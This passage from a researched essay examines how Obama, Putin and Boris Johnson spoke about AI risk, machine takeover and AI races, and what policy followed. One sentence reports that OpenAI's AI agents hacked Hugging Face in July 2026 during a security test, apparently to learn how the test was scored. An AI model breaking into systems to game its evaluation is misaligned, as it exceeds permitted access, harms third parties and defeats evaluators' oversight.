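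The other responses to the request for comments help explain MIRI's satisfaction, because the council could have found plenty of support in them for a much more dismissive line. Ryan Hagemann of the Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, wrote that doomsday scenarios belonged in novels and "high-school debate clubs". Tim Day of the US Chamber of Commerce thought fears of rogue AI rested on a misunderstanding of what AI is. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, the field's main scientific society, said that most AI researchers were sceptical about superintelligence, although it also called for urgent research on safety. On the other side, Manuel Beltran of Boeing wrote that general AI had "dubious benefits and ominous consequences", and Ian Goodfellow of OpenAI suggested public funding for work on aligning AI with its users' values before serious problems arose.

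Bill Hibbard, who had published *Super-Intelligent Machines* in 2002, was less impressed. In *White House OSTP Report Underestimates the Impact of AI*, Hibbard (2016) cited the council's remark that many people had compared the promise of AI to the effects of mobile computing. He thought the right comparison was the first appearance of life on Earth and the evolution of the human brain. He wrote that the people in the White House science office were very clever, and he suspected they were knowingly understating the case "to avoid alarming the public".

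Hibbard feared that wealthy people would buy intelligence and use it to become wealthier, until ordinary people could no longer follow the discussions that decided their future. He was not worried about the Terminator or the Matrix, and expected nothing like them in reality. He wanted the public to have a right to know the purpose and workings of every advanced AI system, and he wanted the government to try to detect such systems as it already did with nuclear weapons.

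He offered no evidence about anyone's motives, and the report is some evidence against him. Officials who wanted to hide the alarming possibilities would probably not have mentioned human extinction or printed a survey giving even odds of human-level AI by 2040. Both appear in the body of the report, though the executive summary, where many busy readers stop, omits superintelligence. That omission looks more like a judgement about what mattered than an attempt to conceal anything.

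Alan Bundy, an AI researcher at the University of Edinburgh, wrote in *Review of “Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence”* (2017) that the council's report "wisely ignores" the Singularity, by which he meant machines surpassing humans and replacing them as the dominant species. "Ignores" is slightly inaccurate, since the report discussed the idea before setting it aside. Bundy complained that the council also avoided hard questions that were much more immediate. He said it left the details of job losses and autonomous weapons for later work and did not discuss how to get explanations from systems whose workings nobody could follow.

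Bundy also wanted the public to understand that a program which plays Go superbly may be useless at everything else. He thought no sensible debate about the Singularity was possible without that understanding, but found nothing about it in the report. Obama began to explain the point when he distinguished general from specialised AI in a popular magazine.

### A settled decision to wait

Obama's main points in the interview match a report that officials from across the government had spent months preparing. He was speaking off the cuff, though, joked about a film, and on general AI committed himself only to "thinking about benchmarks". Most likely, his advisers had briefed him, as he more or less said, and he repeated their view in his own words. Of the four tests, he fails the one about a script, but the matching report makes up for it. A listener in October 2016 could have correctly concluded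 that the US government would treat AI as a matter of jobs, research and cybersecurity, and would monitor the rest.

Obama's response could also be called deflection. Musk had asked for regulation, and Obama answered people like him by making the danger sound funny and far away. Reporters took it as reassurance. Uproxx wrote that he had "eased our robot-centric fears", and Mlot (2016), in *White House*, covered the council's report under a headline telling readers not to worry about killer robots. This fits Edelman's account of political symbols fairly well, since it was comforting to hear that officials had looked into the threat and would monitor it, whether or not anyone did.

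These readings are compatible, because Obama signalled a policy of putting the matter off. He told the public the truth about what his government intended and gave reasons that most experts of the time would have agreed with. It would be wrong to accuse him of hiding a danger he believed in. But waiting was safe only if somebody kept watch and was ready to act, and his government can fairly be criticised for doing much less to ensure that than to explain why waiting was sensible.

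### The subject comes back to the Oval Office

In 2023 President Joe Biden, who had been Obama's vice president, told an audience about a recent Oval Office meeting on whether AI could "overtake human thinking and planning", according to O'Shaughnessy. This is a second-hand report of a few words, and it dates from after ChatGPT, when other leaders were raising the subject too. Still, the president was now discussing concerns that the council had advised seven years earlier should have little impact on policy.

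By November 2023 Obama was a private citizen, but he had kept parts of his 2016 position and was still talking mainly about work. He told The Verge's podcast *Decoder* that the more he looked into AI, the more disruptive he expected it to be, and that people would have to think differently about jobs and the economy. Slashdot's *Former President Obama Warns 'Disruptive' AI May Require Rethinking Jobs* gives the length of the working week and the American link between employment and health insurance as examples.

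He later became more insistent on regulation. Speaking to members of his foundation's leadership programmes, he called for a public regulatory structure and said he had not yet seen an effective one. The Obama Foundation's *President Obama calls for public oversight of AI, warns of disruption ahead* lists the issues he wanted people to organise around: job losses, labels to distinguish real from fabricated content, and safeguards for AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own). The call for safeguards on agents is closer to the question of control than anything he had asked for in 2016.

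In September 2026 Obama urged Democrats to campaign on AI and offer voters a plan for safety (Associated Press, *While Barack Obama urges Democrats to make AI a campaign issue*, 2026). He warned that AI could be "dangerous" if people managed it badly (Reuters, *Obama voices caution on AI, urges Democrats to tackle it, NYT says*, 2026). That week Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, called for the industry to slow down, and Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed. Trump, president again, responded that "negative forces" were "bringing up things that won't happen".

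Obama backed the AI slowdown in a statement on 14 September 2026, calling it a "good and necessary first step". He wrote that he had followed AI for more than a decade and that its potential impact was "not overhyped", according to Hindustan Times' *Obama backs AI slowdown as Trump rejects tighter guardrails* (2026). He described himself as neither an accelerationist who expected a techno-utopia nor a "doomer" who thought AI would inevitably destroy humanity. Gil (2026), in *Barack Obama*, accused him of trying to have it both ways. But someone can think a catastrophe possible without thinking it inevitable, and Obama had held roughly that view in 2016. He had changed his mind about the timing, since in 2016 he expected his grandchildren's generation to deal with general AI if it ever came, and in 2026 he said that the outcome depended on choices people were already making.

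Halfway through its 20 years, the council's forecast looks far too confident. AI has solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics and often finishes software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Obama's worry about hacking was well founded, but the hackers who broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026 were OpenAI's AI agents. They did it during a security test, apparently mainly to find out how the test was scored, according to an August investigation by the evaluator METR.

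## Putin in 2017: who leads in AI, and when it will "eat us"

Less than a year after Obama's interview, Vladimir Putin told Russian schoolchildren that whoever led in AI would rule the world. He was talking about powerful states, although people often quote the remark in discussions of dangerous machines. Three weeks later, at a technology company, he asked its head when AI would "eat us". That question was about the machines themselves, but it drew much less attention.

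### The open lesson in Yaroslavl

On 1 September 2017, the Day of Knowledge, when Russian schools go back, Putin attended a careers forum in Yaroslavl. Employers such as the space agency Roscosmos and the nuclear company Rosatom came to help talented pupils choose a profession, according to RIA Novosti's *President of Russia* (2017). Putin also gave an "open lesson", which schools around the country watched by satellite link. *'Whoever leads in AI will rule the world'* (2017), from the Russian state-funded broadcaster RT, reports that the lesson lasted 45 minutes and had an audience of more than a million people.

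Putin called AI the future of all humankind, with "colossal opportunities" but also threats that were hard to predict. In RT's translation, he said that whoever took the lead in AI would "become the ruler of the world". He added that he did not want anyone to monopolise the field, and promised that if Russia led it, Russia would share its know-how with the whole world, as it already shared its nuclear technology.

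Other English versions differ slightly. GantNews, an American news site, reports that Putin hoped no single "pair of hands" would hold a monopoly. Associated Press' *Vladimir Putin says the leader in artificial intelligence 'will be the ruler of the world'* (2017) reports that he called a "monopolist position" strongly undesirable. He also forecast that drones would fight future wars, and that a side whose drones had all been destroyed would have to surrender. The Russian for "ruler of the world" is *vlastelin mira*, which the business outlet RBC used in its headline when Putin returned to the subject in 2026. *Vlastelin* is a grand, old-fashioned word, familiar to Russians from the title of *The Lord of the Rings*.

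The Kremlin's English text, *National open lesson Russia Focused on the Future* (2017), covers only the opening remarks and does not include the famous sentence. Putin began by telling the pupils that he would not stick to any particular logic, then talked mostly about competition. He said that some countries had far more people than Russia and others had much more effective technology and administration, so Russia needed "qualitatively new advances" to keep its sovereignty. He added that he meant competitors, not enemies.

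Putin also listed promising career fields, including space, energy, transport, biology and cognitive science. AI was not among them, so he probably spoke about it later, while talking with the pupils. RT reports that he also discussed the human brain and using eye movements to operate machines. The sentence may have come up around then, but what prompted it is unclear.

Putin had already mentioned AI in July, when a pupil at a centre for gifted children in Sochi asked him about biotechnology. He called biotechnology a key area of development "along with digital technologies and artificial intelligence", according to the Kremlin's *Meeting with students from Sirius Educational Centre* (2017).

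### Who the ruler would be

In every version of Putin's sentence, somebody rules the world through AI. GantNews took him to mean a country. AIwire's *Putin* (2017) guessed that he meant a company, a country or a region such as the European Union. Neither took him to mean that AI itself would rule. He feared that one state would dominate the others, not that machines would take over.

His remedy, sharing know-how, would make a monopoly less likely, but it would not help people control a machine that had escaped its makers. It could make matters worse by letting more countries build such a machine.

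Two of Putin's remarks could be read as referring to takeover. The threats he called "difficult to predict" might have included it, but he named none of them, so the phrase could cover almost anything. His dislike of monopoly also resembles a worry among people who study superintelligence. Meyer (2017), in *Vladimir Putin Says Whoever Leads in Artificial Intelligence Will Rule the World*, linked it to Bostrom and Musk, who feared that progress to superintelligence might be so fast that the leading project would leave all its rivals behind. That would give enormous power to whoever owned the leading AI, or to the AI itself.

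The resemblance is limited, because Putin mentioned neither superintelligence nor a sudden leap in what AI could do. He had just warned children about countries with better technology, and that concern is enough to explain why he disliked the idea of a foreign monopoly.

Human commanders also control the drones in his forecast, so that remark isn't about takeover either. The forecast was half right. Drones have become central to the war in Ukraine, which Russia widened with its full-scale invasion in 2022, but both armies have lost enormous numbers of them without surrendering.

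### "They don't think"

On 21 September Putin visited the Moscow headquarters of Yandex, Russia's largest technology company, two days before its twentieth anniversary. The Moscow Times cited Russian reports that employees had to stay in their seats for half an hour before Putin arrived, and that the Kremlin had asked for "young and optimistic faces" around him.

Putin was in a joking mood when Yandex showed him Alisa, its voice assistant. He asked it whether people were mistreating it there. The program replied that it would take this into account, and Putin remarked that it was refusing to answer. Engineers told him they had first trained Alisa on Russian classics, which made it so gloomy that it drove people crazy.

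During the tour, as the chief executive, Arkady Volozh, was explaining what AI could do, Putin asked him when it would "eat us". IBTimes UK reports the exchange, citing RT. Volozh paused and said, "I hope never." He added that AI was not the first machine to be better than people at something. An excavator digs better than a person with a shovel, he said, but excavators don't eat us. He had started on cars, which move faster than we do, when Putin interrupted: "They don't think." Volozh then returned to the benefits of AI.

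The state news agency TASS gave a milder version of the exchange in *Yandex forecasts industrial revolution in 2020s*. There, Putin wonders when AI will "consume" human intelligence, Volozh hopes that it never will, and neither mentions an excavator. "Eat us" suggests a fear that machines will destroy or subdue us, while consuming human intelligence may mean only taking over our mental work. The second reading fits the opening of the TASS story, which reports Yandex's assurance that AI would hardly ever replace human intelligence.

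RT's wording is probably closer to what Putin said, because Volozh's reply about excavators makes little sense unless the question was about eating people. TASS also put quotation marks around the verb alone, so "human intelligence" may be the agency's paraphrase. If RT's wording is right, this was the closest Putin came in 2017 to talking about machine takeover.

Putin's three words also pointed to the weakness in Volozh's argument, though they did not spell it out. Volozh was right that a machine can outdo people at a task without threatening them, and this is a fair answer to fears about specialised AI. But an excavator is safe largely because it has no aims and stops when the driver gets out. People who worry about superintelligence have in mind a machine that makes plans and might plan around attempts to stop it, which the excavator comparison leaves out.

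Nothing followed from the question. Unlike the general whom Reagan asked about *WarGames*, Volozh was a businessman with a product to show, and he had good reason to be reassuring and no duty to report back. If anyone deflected the subject, it was Volozh. IBTimes UK wrote that Putin had "expressed fears" about AI, which is rather strong for a quip made on a company tour by a man who had been teasing a voice assistant.

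Infox.ru's *«Я никогда ничего и не боялся»* (2026) reports that Putin returned to the subject in 2020, when he discussed a machine uprising, and again in August 2026, when he asked an AI specialist at a meeting with students and young scientists in Novosibirsk what threats neural networks posed to humanity. RIA Novosti's *Путин рассказал, что не боится угроз от ИИ-технологий* (2026) reports that he told the meeting he had never been afraid of such threats.

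### How the sentence became a slogan about an arms race

Musk responded to the open lesson by tweeting "It begins". He added that competition between countries for AI superiority was the "most likely cause of WW3", according to EWDN's *Putin to Russian students*. The month before, he and more than a hundred other technology leaders had called on the United Nations to ban autonomous weapons. Musk's warnings about AI had mostly concerned machines beyond human control, but in these tweets he was worried about governments.

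Putin had some grounds for asking when AI would "eat us". EWDN cites Gregory Allen, a researcher at the Center for a New American Security, who noted that people still operated Russia's military robots remotely. In April 2017, the defence ministry had announced a plan to give the army robotic units by 2025 that could fight and kill without a human operator.

Some outlets reported that Putin intended to take over the world with AI. Meyer pointed out that Putin had not said this and had spoken against a monopoly. Russia was also unlikely to manage it. Quartz observed at the time that the country had little presence in mainstream AI research. A country in that position has good reason to fear that somebody else will win, and Putin's remarks to the children read most naturally as an expression of that fear.

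Out of context, however, Putin's sentence sounds like a threat, which made it a convenient opening for writers on military competition. *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018), an article in the *Texas National Security Review*, begins with it. The article credits Putin with bringing AI out of the laboratories and the basement of the Pentagon to "the forefront of international politics". It quotes his line about unpredictable threats, but its opening leaves out his objection to a monopoly and his promise to share the technology.

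Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge argued in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018) that talk of an AI race is dangerous even if no race has begun, because it can encourage developers and governments to cut corners on safety and can make conflict more likely.

A simple example shows how this could happen. Suppose two states are developing AI, and each can be careful or hurry. If both make the same choice, each has a 50 per cent chance of coming first. If only one hurries, its chance rises to 80 per cent and the other's falls to 20. Hurrying therefore adds 30 percentage points to a state's chance of winning, whatever the other state does. Suppose it also causes accidents that do the state an expected 5 units of harm. If coming first is worth 10 units, hurrying gains a state 3 and loses it 5, so both are careful. But if both governments believe that the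 winner will rule the world, they may value coming first at 100. Hurrying then gains each of them 30 and still loses it 5, so both hurry. Each has the same 50 per cent chance of winning as if both had been careful, but also the expected harm from accidents.

In this example, only the governments' belief about the prize has changed, and a memorable sentence from a president could change such a belief. Putin's sentence probably did not do so on its own. In July 2017, six weeks before the open lesson, China's government had published a plan to lead the world in AI, and military planners already knew that the technology mattered. Putin more likely gave a good quotation to people who already believed in a race.

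By contrast, if the winner kept a promise to share its technology with everyone, winning would be worth less and countries would have less reason to hurry. But a country that is behind gains from promising to share whether or not it means it, because it gives up nothing unless it wins, and the promise may persuade the countries ahead to share first. For the reasons Farrell and Rabin give, other governments could learn very little from such a promise.

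### From the lesson to a national strategy

Putin repeated his claim on 30 May 2019, at a meeting on AI at School 21, a Moscow programming school set up by the state and the bank Sberbank. He said that anyone who could secure a monopoly in AI would "rule the world", according to TASS's *Putin notes importance of developing AI technology for quick decisions*. This time he also set out a policy, saying that Russia had to ensure its "technological sovereignty" in AI because its economy and defence depended on it. He wanted both algorithms for highly specialised tasks and "universal solutions" that would work in any industry. By "universal solutions" he may have meant general AI, but the phrase could equally describe versatile software.

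Defense One's *Putin Drops Hints about Upcoming National AI Strategy* (2019) describes more of the plan. Putin called for retraining programmes, public-private partnerships, patent protection, and new laws that would encourage AI while safeguarding citizens' rights. He offered to talk personally to any company that hesitated to join in. He and his ministers also raised the possibility of investing up to $1.4 billion over the next several years.

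The strategy was due in June, but Putin didn't approve it until 10 October 2019, 25 months after the open lesson. His decree, *On the Development of Artificial Intelligence in the Russian Federation* (Kremlin, 2019), ordered the government to draw up a federal AI project by 15 December and to report to him on progress every year. The strategy runs to 2030 and sets goals for research, software, data, computer chips, training and law, many with a 2024 deadline. Some were extremely ambitious, such as developing microprocessors by 2024 that were as fast and energy-efficient as any in the world.

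Putin's worry about monopoly also appears in the strategy. According to one paragraph, a few leading players on the world market are building barriers to keep others out and secure their dominance. The strategy's aim is for Russia to enter "the group of world leaders" and so stay technologically independent, which is more modest than ruling the world. A month later Putin told a conference in Moscow that Russia should become "one of the global leaders" in AI, as TASS reported.

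The open lesson was a fairly good signal of this policy. Putin spoke off the cuff and announced no programme, but he returned to the theme and then signed a decree on it, slightly after the two-year limit for follow-through. Anyone who concluded in 2017 that the Russian state would prioritise AI, for fear of depending on other countries, was right.

The lesson probably didn't cause the strategy. The strategy is based partly on presidential decrees about science and the information society from December 2016 and May 2017, before Putin spoke in Yaroslavl. Defense One describes a steady build-up of conferences and public statements by Russian academics, officials and business people, and Putin pointed out in May 2019 that many other countries already had strategies.

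### Strong AI as a goal

In 2016 the White House treated general AI as a distant possibility for officials to monitor. The Russian strategy, which came two years after Putin objected at Yandex that excavators don't think, makes it a goal of government-funded research. Basic research "must be aimed" at new results that include the creation of strong AI, which is expected to solve various problems, think, interact and adapt to changing conditions as a person does. The priorities include systems that teach themselves, systems that break a hard task into parts without help, and computer models of how a bee swarm or an ant hill makes decisions.

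The strategy gives the dangers of strong AI half a sentence. It says that creating strong AI may lead to positive changes, but also to "negative consequences caused by the social and technological changes" that come with AI. That phrase could cover anything from unemployment to catastrophe. It attributes the harm to changes in society and technology and does not mention what the machine itself might do.

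Elsewhere, the strategy includes safety as a general principle. It prohibits using AI to harm people or organisations on purpose, and requires those who carry out the strategy to prevent or minimise the risk of negative consequences. It also calls for common security standards for software, including fault tolerance, and ethical rules for how people interact with AI. The strategy says neural networks are extremely hard to interpret, but treats this mainly as an obstacle to adoption, because people may reject results they don't understand. It warns that excessive regulation could slow AI down, and instructs officials to inform the public about the technology's benefits and safety.

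The strategy comes closest to a rule about control in a passage on making AI easier to introduce. It proposes that the law allow AI systems to take individual decisions, including some on behalf of the state, but not decisions that might infringe people's rights and interests. It also excludes state functions that protect the safety of the public and the nation. These are sensible limits on what officials may delegate to a machine, but nothing in the strategy deals with a machine that exceeds its authority.

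One provision resembles Obama's benchmarks. The strategy calls for research to forecast how AI will develop and what social and ethical effects it will have, and requires officials to consider the results in their decisions. The wording is firmer than the American recommendation to keep a list of milestones, but it doesn't instruct forecasters to look for danger in particular. The strategy also directs scientists to build much of what the forecasters would need to watch for.

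The decree requires the government to set aside funds for AI in every federal budget from 2020 to 2030, but it doesn't specify an amount, and the $1.4 billion of the previous May was only a possibility. Park Geun-hye had at least named a sum that journalists could check. Still, the requirement is more than most leaders' remarks about AI had produced by then. The funds are for building AI, and the strategy doesn't reserve any of them for keeping strong AI under control.

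### The promise to share

Putin's promise applied only if Russia took the lead in AI. Few people outside the country would say it has, so he hasn't broken the promise. A promise that depends on something unlikely is about as safe for a leader as the vague warnings that Snyder and Borghard describe.

The promise was also smaller than it sounds. Russia shares nuclear technology mainly by selling it. Rosatom builds power stations abroad under contract and supplies their fuel, while Russia keeps its weapons technology to itself. On that model, sharing AI would mean exporting civilian products on Russia's terms.

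The 2019 strategy fits this reading quite well. It calls for a significant share of the world market for Russian AI and fewer administrative barriers to civilian exports. It goes further towards sharing with open-source libraries, which are collections of AI code that anyone can download and use. Russian specialists were to receive money and other incentives for contributing to them, as well as scientific credit for successful work, and by 2024 they were to have created libraries used worldwide. But the strategy also requires Russia to rely mainly on its own AI technology, store data primarily inside the country and give Russian authorities and organisations priority access to it.

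In later speeches, Putin talked more about others' monopolies on AI than about sharing it. TASS's *Russia needs to mass implement AI in all areas this decade — Putin* reports that in November 2022 he set the goal of introducing AI throughout the economy and the state within the decade. GZERO Media's *Putin takes aim at West’s “AI monopoly”* reports that at a later conference he warned against a Western monopoly and promised a more ambitious strategy.

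On 19 November 2026, after meeting Donald Trump and Xi Jinping in Shenzhen, Putin declared that Russia had a "global advantage" in AI, according to RT's *Путин заявил о глобальном преимуществе России в сфере искусственного интеллекта* (2026). If he believed that, it was arguably time for Russia to share its AI know-how, as he had said in 2017 it would if it became the leader.

A week later, Putin returned to his old statement about AI at a conference in Moscow. RBC's *Путин пересмотрел свои слова о «властелине мира» в сфере ИИ* (2026) reported that he had revised it by saying that even the newest models did not guarantee superiority unless people and autonomous systems worked together. Infox.ru's *Страна-лидер в ИИ станет властелином миро — Путин* (2026) reported that he had repeated it and reminded the audience that he had said it ten years earlier. He may well have done both. Infox.ru also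 reported him saying that Russia must never let anyone abroad make everything stop working at the press of a button.

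## Boris Johnson at the United Nations in 2019: Terminators and a call for global principles

Sixteen days before Putin signed Russia's AI strategy, Boris Johnson asked the United Nations General Assembly whether AI would mean helpful robots or "pink eyed terminators sent back from the future to cull the human race". He had been British prime minister for two months, and this was his first speech to the Assembly. He spoke almost entirely about technology, on a day when people in Britain were asking whether he would resign.

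### A bad day to be in New York

On 24 September 2019, the day of the speech, the UK Supreme Court ruled unanimously that Johnson's advice to the Queen to suspend Parliament until 14 October was unlawful. The court held that the advice had the effect of frustrating Parliament and that the suspension was therefore void (UK Human Rights Blog, 2019). The ruling threw Johnson's plan to leave the European Union by 31 October into crisis, and opposition politicians called for him to resign.

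Johnson phoned the Queen from New York and met the Irish prime minister, Leo Varadkar, who still saw a "wide gap" between Britain and the EU, according to CNN. A source in Johnson's office said he would not resign and would fly home overnight, straight after his speech, RTÉ reported. Parliament was due to sit again at 11.30 the next morning.

Johnson began speaking shortly before ten at night, after more than 12 hours of speeches. The official recording, the United Nations' *United Kingdom* (2019), lasts 16 minutes and 37 seconds.

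### What he said, in order

The government's published text, Johnson's *PM speech to the UN General Assembly* (2019), runs to about 2,070 words. The main passages come in this order:

| Passage | Words |
|---|---|
| People may not control digital technology as they controlled earlier tools | 76 |
| Surveillance, data, algorithms and censorship | 522 |
| AI: robot carers or Terminators | 28 |
| Synthetic biology: new livers or limbless chickens | 33 |
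| Nanotechnology: cures or robots multiplying in our cells | 21 |
| Prometheus, and the rejection of "anti-scientific pessimism" | 218 |
| Reasons for optimism | 325 |
| Human rights, values and global principles | 368 |
| Invitation to a summit in London | 156 |

The rest of the speech consists of greetings, his reasons for choosing the subject and a closing flourish. Of the 28 words on AI, 14 are about the Terminators, which is about seven seconds of speech at his average pace. He did not mention AI by name anywhere else.

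Johnson's opening claim was about people's control over information about themselves, though it could have introduced a speech about machine takeover. He said that print, steam, aviation and atomic energy had given people new tools "which we controlled", and that this was "not necessarily the case in the digital age". He then went straight on to how hard it is to hide one's thoughts from Google.

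In the next passage, by far the longest in the speech, Johnson imagined cities full of sensors, a mattress that monitors nightmares and a fridge that beeps for more cheese, all sending records of people's habits to a "great cloud of data". He compared data to crude oil and said nobody knew who should own the wells. He said a future version of Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant, would "pretend to take orders" while watching its owner.

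Johnson's Alexa only pretends to obey, which is close to what worries people who study superintelligence, but it has no plans of its own. It belongs to a system that he said somebody could use to keep every citizen under constant surveillance. He added that some governments were already censoring messages automatically.

Johnson then asked whether machines alone should decide who gets a mortgage, insurance or surgery. "How do you plead with an algorithm?" he said. He came closest here to treating a loss of human control as a serious matter, though in these cases a bank or hospital has handed the decision to a machine and could take it back. Two weeks later, Putin's strategy proposed limits on such decisions.

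After explaining that the "unintended consequences of the internet" had caught governments unawares, Johnson asked his three questions about AI, synthetic biology and nanotechnology. In each, he described a possible benefit and then a possible horror. The three technologies match those in Bill Joy's 2000 essay almost exactly, although there is no evidence that Johnson had read it. The chickens in his speech may have come from Churchill, as Gizmodo Australia suggested. In *Fifty Years Hence*, the essay that mentions Čapek's robots, Churchill expected people to grow chicken breasts and wings without the rest of the bird, and Johnson had written a biography of Churchill.

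Johnson then made fun of people who have the fears he had just raised. He said the Greeks cursed whoever invented the ship and that people in 1829 thought the human frame could not withstand the speed of Stephenson's Rocket, an early steam locomotive. He put opponents of vaccination in the same tradition and declared, "I totally reject this anti-scientific pessimism." He treated surveillance differently, having insisted earlier that digital authoritarianism was an "emerging reality" and not a dystopian fantasy. He was therefore asking his audience to take surveillance seriously but to laugh at some other fears, including the fear of Terminators.

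Johnson's reasons for optimism were mostly practical. They included medical robots smaller than a red blood cell, better hearing implants, a London company's navigation app for blind people, a British 3D-printed rocket engine, and mobile banking in Africa.

### What the principles were meant to control

Johnson said the world could become either "Orwellian", with technology designed for censorship and control, or free and open to debate. He quoted the 1948 Universal Declaration of Human Rights on free expression, privacy and the right to seek information, and said he feared the declaration would mean nothing unless new technology reflected its spirit.

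Johnson proposed that companies and researchers design technology from the outset for "freedom, openness and pluralism" and be open about the ethical judgements in their designs. He also wanted countries that shared these values to speak up in the standards bodies that write technical rules, and governments to agree on a common set of global principles.

These proposals suit the dangers he had discussed for 522 words. If a company designs a speaker that keeps recordings in the home, nobody can collect them centrally. If a lender has to disclose how its program weighs applications, a rejected applicant has grounds to contest the decision. Standards matter too, because a feature that helps the police follow people across a city spreads much faster once it is built into standard equipment.

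Johnson's proposals would do little about a machine that its makers could not control. His demand that technology should "reflect our values by design" told designers which values to choose. It sounds like what AI researchers call alignment, but alignment means getting a system to pursue the goals that people intend. The worry about superintelligence is that a designer with excellent values may not know how to make a very capable machine adopt them, or how to check whether it has. Publishing the designer's ethical judgements would not help if the machine did not follow them. Johnson did not ask for research on this problem, tests of dangerous systems or a means of shutting them down.

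### How the press covered it

Most general news reports led with the jokes. Arab News' *Johnson* (2019), a report by Ted Anthony of the Associated Press, opened with the Terminators, the chickens and the fridge, and called the speech "a caffeinated screed". Dawn's *Limbless chickens, killer robots* (2019), a report by Agence France-Presse, described "laughs and baffled looks" in a largely deserted hall, but also explained that the speech's serious subject was technology's capacity to control citizens.

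Some outlets made the speech sound more like a warning about AI than it was. Verdict, a technology news site, reported that Johnson had called AI the next scientific revolution, but in that passage he had spoken only of "the digital age". Gizmodo Australia reported dire warnings about "the rise of killer robots" based on those 14 words.

UN News (2019), by contrast, gave a sober account of the global principles and the summit. The trade press also concentrated on the summit. ITPro's *Boris Johnson summons world leaders for tech summit* listed voice assistants, nanotechnology and machine learning among the technologies whose regulation the summit would cover. Johnson's jokes probably did his proposal some harm, since far more people heard about the chickens than about the standards bodies.

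### Was he changing the subject?

Johnson gave the speech on the day the court ruled against him, and its memorable lines gave editors other material for headlines. He did not mention the ruling. He mentioned Brexit once, comparing it to the punishment of Prometheus, whose liver an eagle ate every day for ever. The jokes may have been meant to distract people from the ruling.

In a South African newspaper column, *Boris's fake Don Quixote lances scrutiny of dark AI arts*, Butler (2019) accused Johnson of planning to use algorithms to get round the democratic process at home. Butler suspected that Johnson had played the clown at the UN, joking about such methods, to distract attention from this plan.

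The theme of the speech was almost certainly settled before the ruling. The judges ruled in the morning in London and Johnson spoke late that evening in New York, which left time to add some jokes. But Johnson also quoted the Universal Declaration, gave a well-researched list of British inventions and invited every member state to a summit. Officials are unlikely to have prepared all that in an afternoon while also dealing with a constitutional crisis. The comic images and Greek myths were typical of Johnson.

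The jokes also failed to distract from the ruling. Both news agencies mentioned it near the top of their reports and noted that he had avoided it. Johnson most likely gave the speech he had planned and was happy not to talk about Parliament.

Johnson made machine takeover look silly by putting it next to a limbless chicken, and he then attacked pessimists, but hardly anyone was pressing him to act on it. When the *Daily Mirror* asked experts that year what the new prime minister should do, Haydn Belfield of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, which studies threats to human survival, wrote that Johnson "doesn't need to worry about the Terminator". Belfield said he should worry instead about criminals and terrorists using new tools, for example to fake a video of him threatening Iran. Belfield may have been dismissing only the film's version of the danger. Even so, his advice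 suggests that Johnson's joke wasn't deflecting much pressure to act. The joke also tells us very little about the Johnson government's policy on general AI.

### Who wrote it

The speech's author is not publicly known. Much of it sounds like Johnson, who studied classics at Oxford. Few speechwriters would have given a prime minister the phrase *protos heuretes*, Greek for the first inventor of something. The published text also includes remarks he must have improvised, such as telling delegates he could see them working on their iPads, so officials seem to have corrected the script afterwards to match what he said. The Terminators were probably in the original script, because they belong to a set of three carefully matched questions.

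The other possible influence on the speech is Dominic Cummings, Johnson's chief adviser, who was far more interested in advanced AI than Johnson. Cummings wrote about the safety of general AI on his blog in March 2019, a few months before he went to Downing Street. In January 2020 he advertised for unconventional recruits and put a quotation from Eliezer Yudkowsky at the top. Yudkowsky co-founded MIRI, the Californian institute that welcomed the White House report in 2016, and had been warning about superintelligence for years.

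The day after the speech, Cummings's office brought scientists to Downing Street to discuss a British version of Darpa, the American defence research agency. Times Higher Education's *Dominic Cummings’ science obsession* reports that the science minister chaired the meeting and that the government's chief scientific adviser attended. The meeting had little in common with the speech beyond an enthusiasm for science, since it was about funding risky research and the speech was mostly about privacy and censorship.

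In June 2021, seven months after leaving Downing Street, Cummings said the government should be concentrating heavily on general AI but was not, although he had tried to change that while he worked there. He thought the first country to acquire general AI might be able to "subdue" all the others "and destroy us all", according to The Journal's *Dominic Cummings steps up criticism of Boris Johnson's suitability for office*.

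By then Cummings was campaigning against Johnson, and called Downing Street a branch of the "entertainment industry", so his account deserves some skepticism. But he was also admitting that he had failed to persuade a prime minister he had worked beside for more than a year, and he had little reason to invent that. Cummings may well have suggested technology as the theme of the UN speech, but if he hoped to make general AI a priority, the speech did not achieve that.

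### What became of the London summit

Johnson invited UN member states to London in 2020, where Britain would assemble "the broadest possible coalition" and seek agreement on global principles for emerging technology, as Computer Weekly's *PM invites global leaders to discuss ethics in tech* reported.

The summit did not take place that year because of the pandemic. In June 2020 Johnson opened London Tech Week, a virtual industry event, with a video about how the "wizardry of technology" had kept people in touch during lockdown, according to UKTN's *Prime Minister Boris Johnson launches London Tech Week’s virtual sessions* (2020).

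When Johnson next addressed the General Assembly, by video in September 2020, he spoke about COVID-19 throughout and did not mention AI. He listed the international events that Britain would host in 2021, including the G7 meeting and the COP26 climate conference, but not the technology summit. An Associated Press report in the Daily Herald (2020) found his tone more measured than in the "rambling address" of the year before.

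For comparison, the 2020 speech shows how Johnson talked when he had a policy. He set out a five-point plan against future pandemics and promised up to £571 million for COVAX, a scheme to distribute vaccines around the world, and £340 million over four years for the World Health Organization. He also complained that people had treated Bill Gates's 2015 warning of a pandemic like a Microsoft error message, "clicking 'ok' and carrying on". Johnson applied this complaint only to disease, though it would also fit other rare disasters that experts warn about.

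Britain finally held a technology summit, the Future Tech Forum, at London's Science Museum on 29 and 30 November 2021. In her opening speech, *Future Tech Forum*, the digital secretary, Nadine Dorries, told delegates that Johnson had announced "this summit" at the UN in 2019, and she repeated his phrase about the broadest possible coalition. The UK Government's *Future Tech Forum Chair's Report* instead called the event a commitment under Britain's G7 presidency. Both accounts could be true, since Britain chaired the G7 in 2021 and could have used the presidency to revive Johnson's earlier promise.

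The Forum may have been the summit Johnson promised, but it was much smaller. He had invited the whole United Nations, and delegates came from just over 20 "like-minded democratic countries", according to the closing statement, the UK Government's *Future Tech Forum* (2021). The delegates reaffirmed democratic values and promised to keep talking, but they did not agree on a set of global principles. Britain undertook to publish a report and look for areas where governments could cooperate. The pandemic is a good explanation for why the Forum took place two months after the two-year limit for follow-through, but it explains less well why no principles were agreed.

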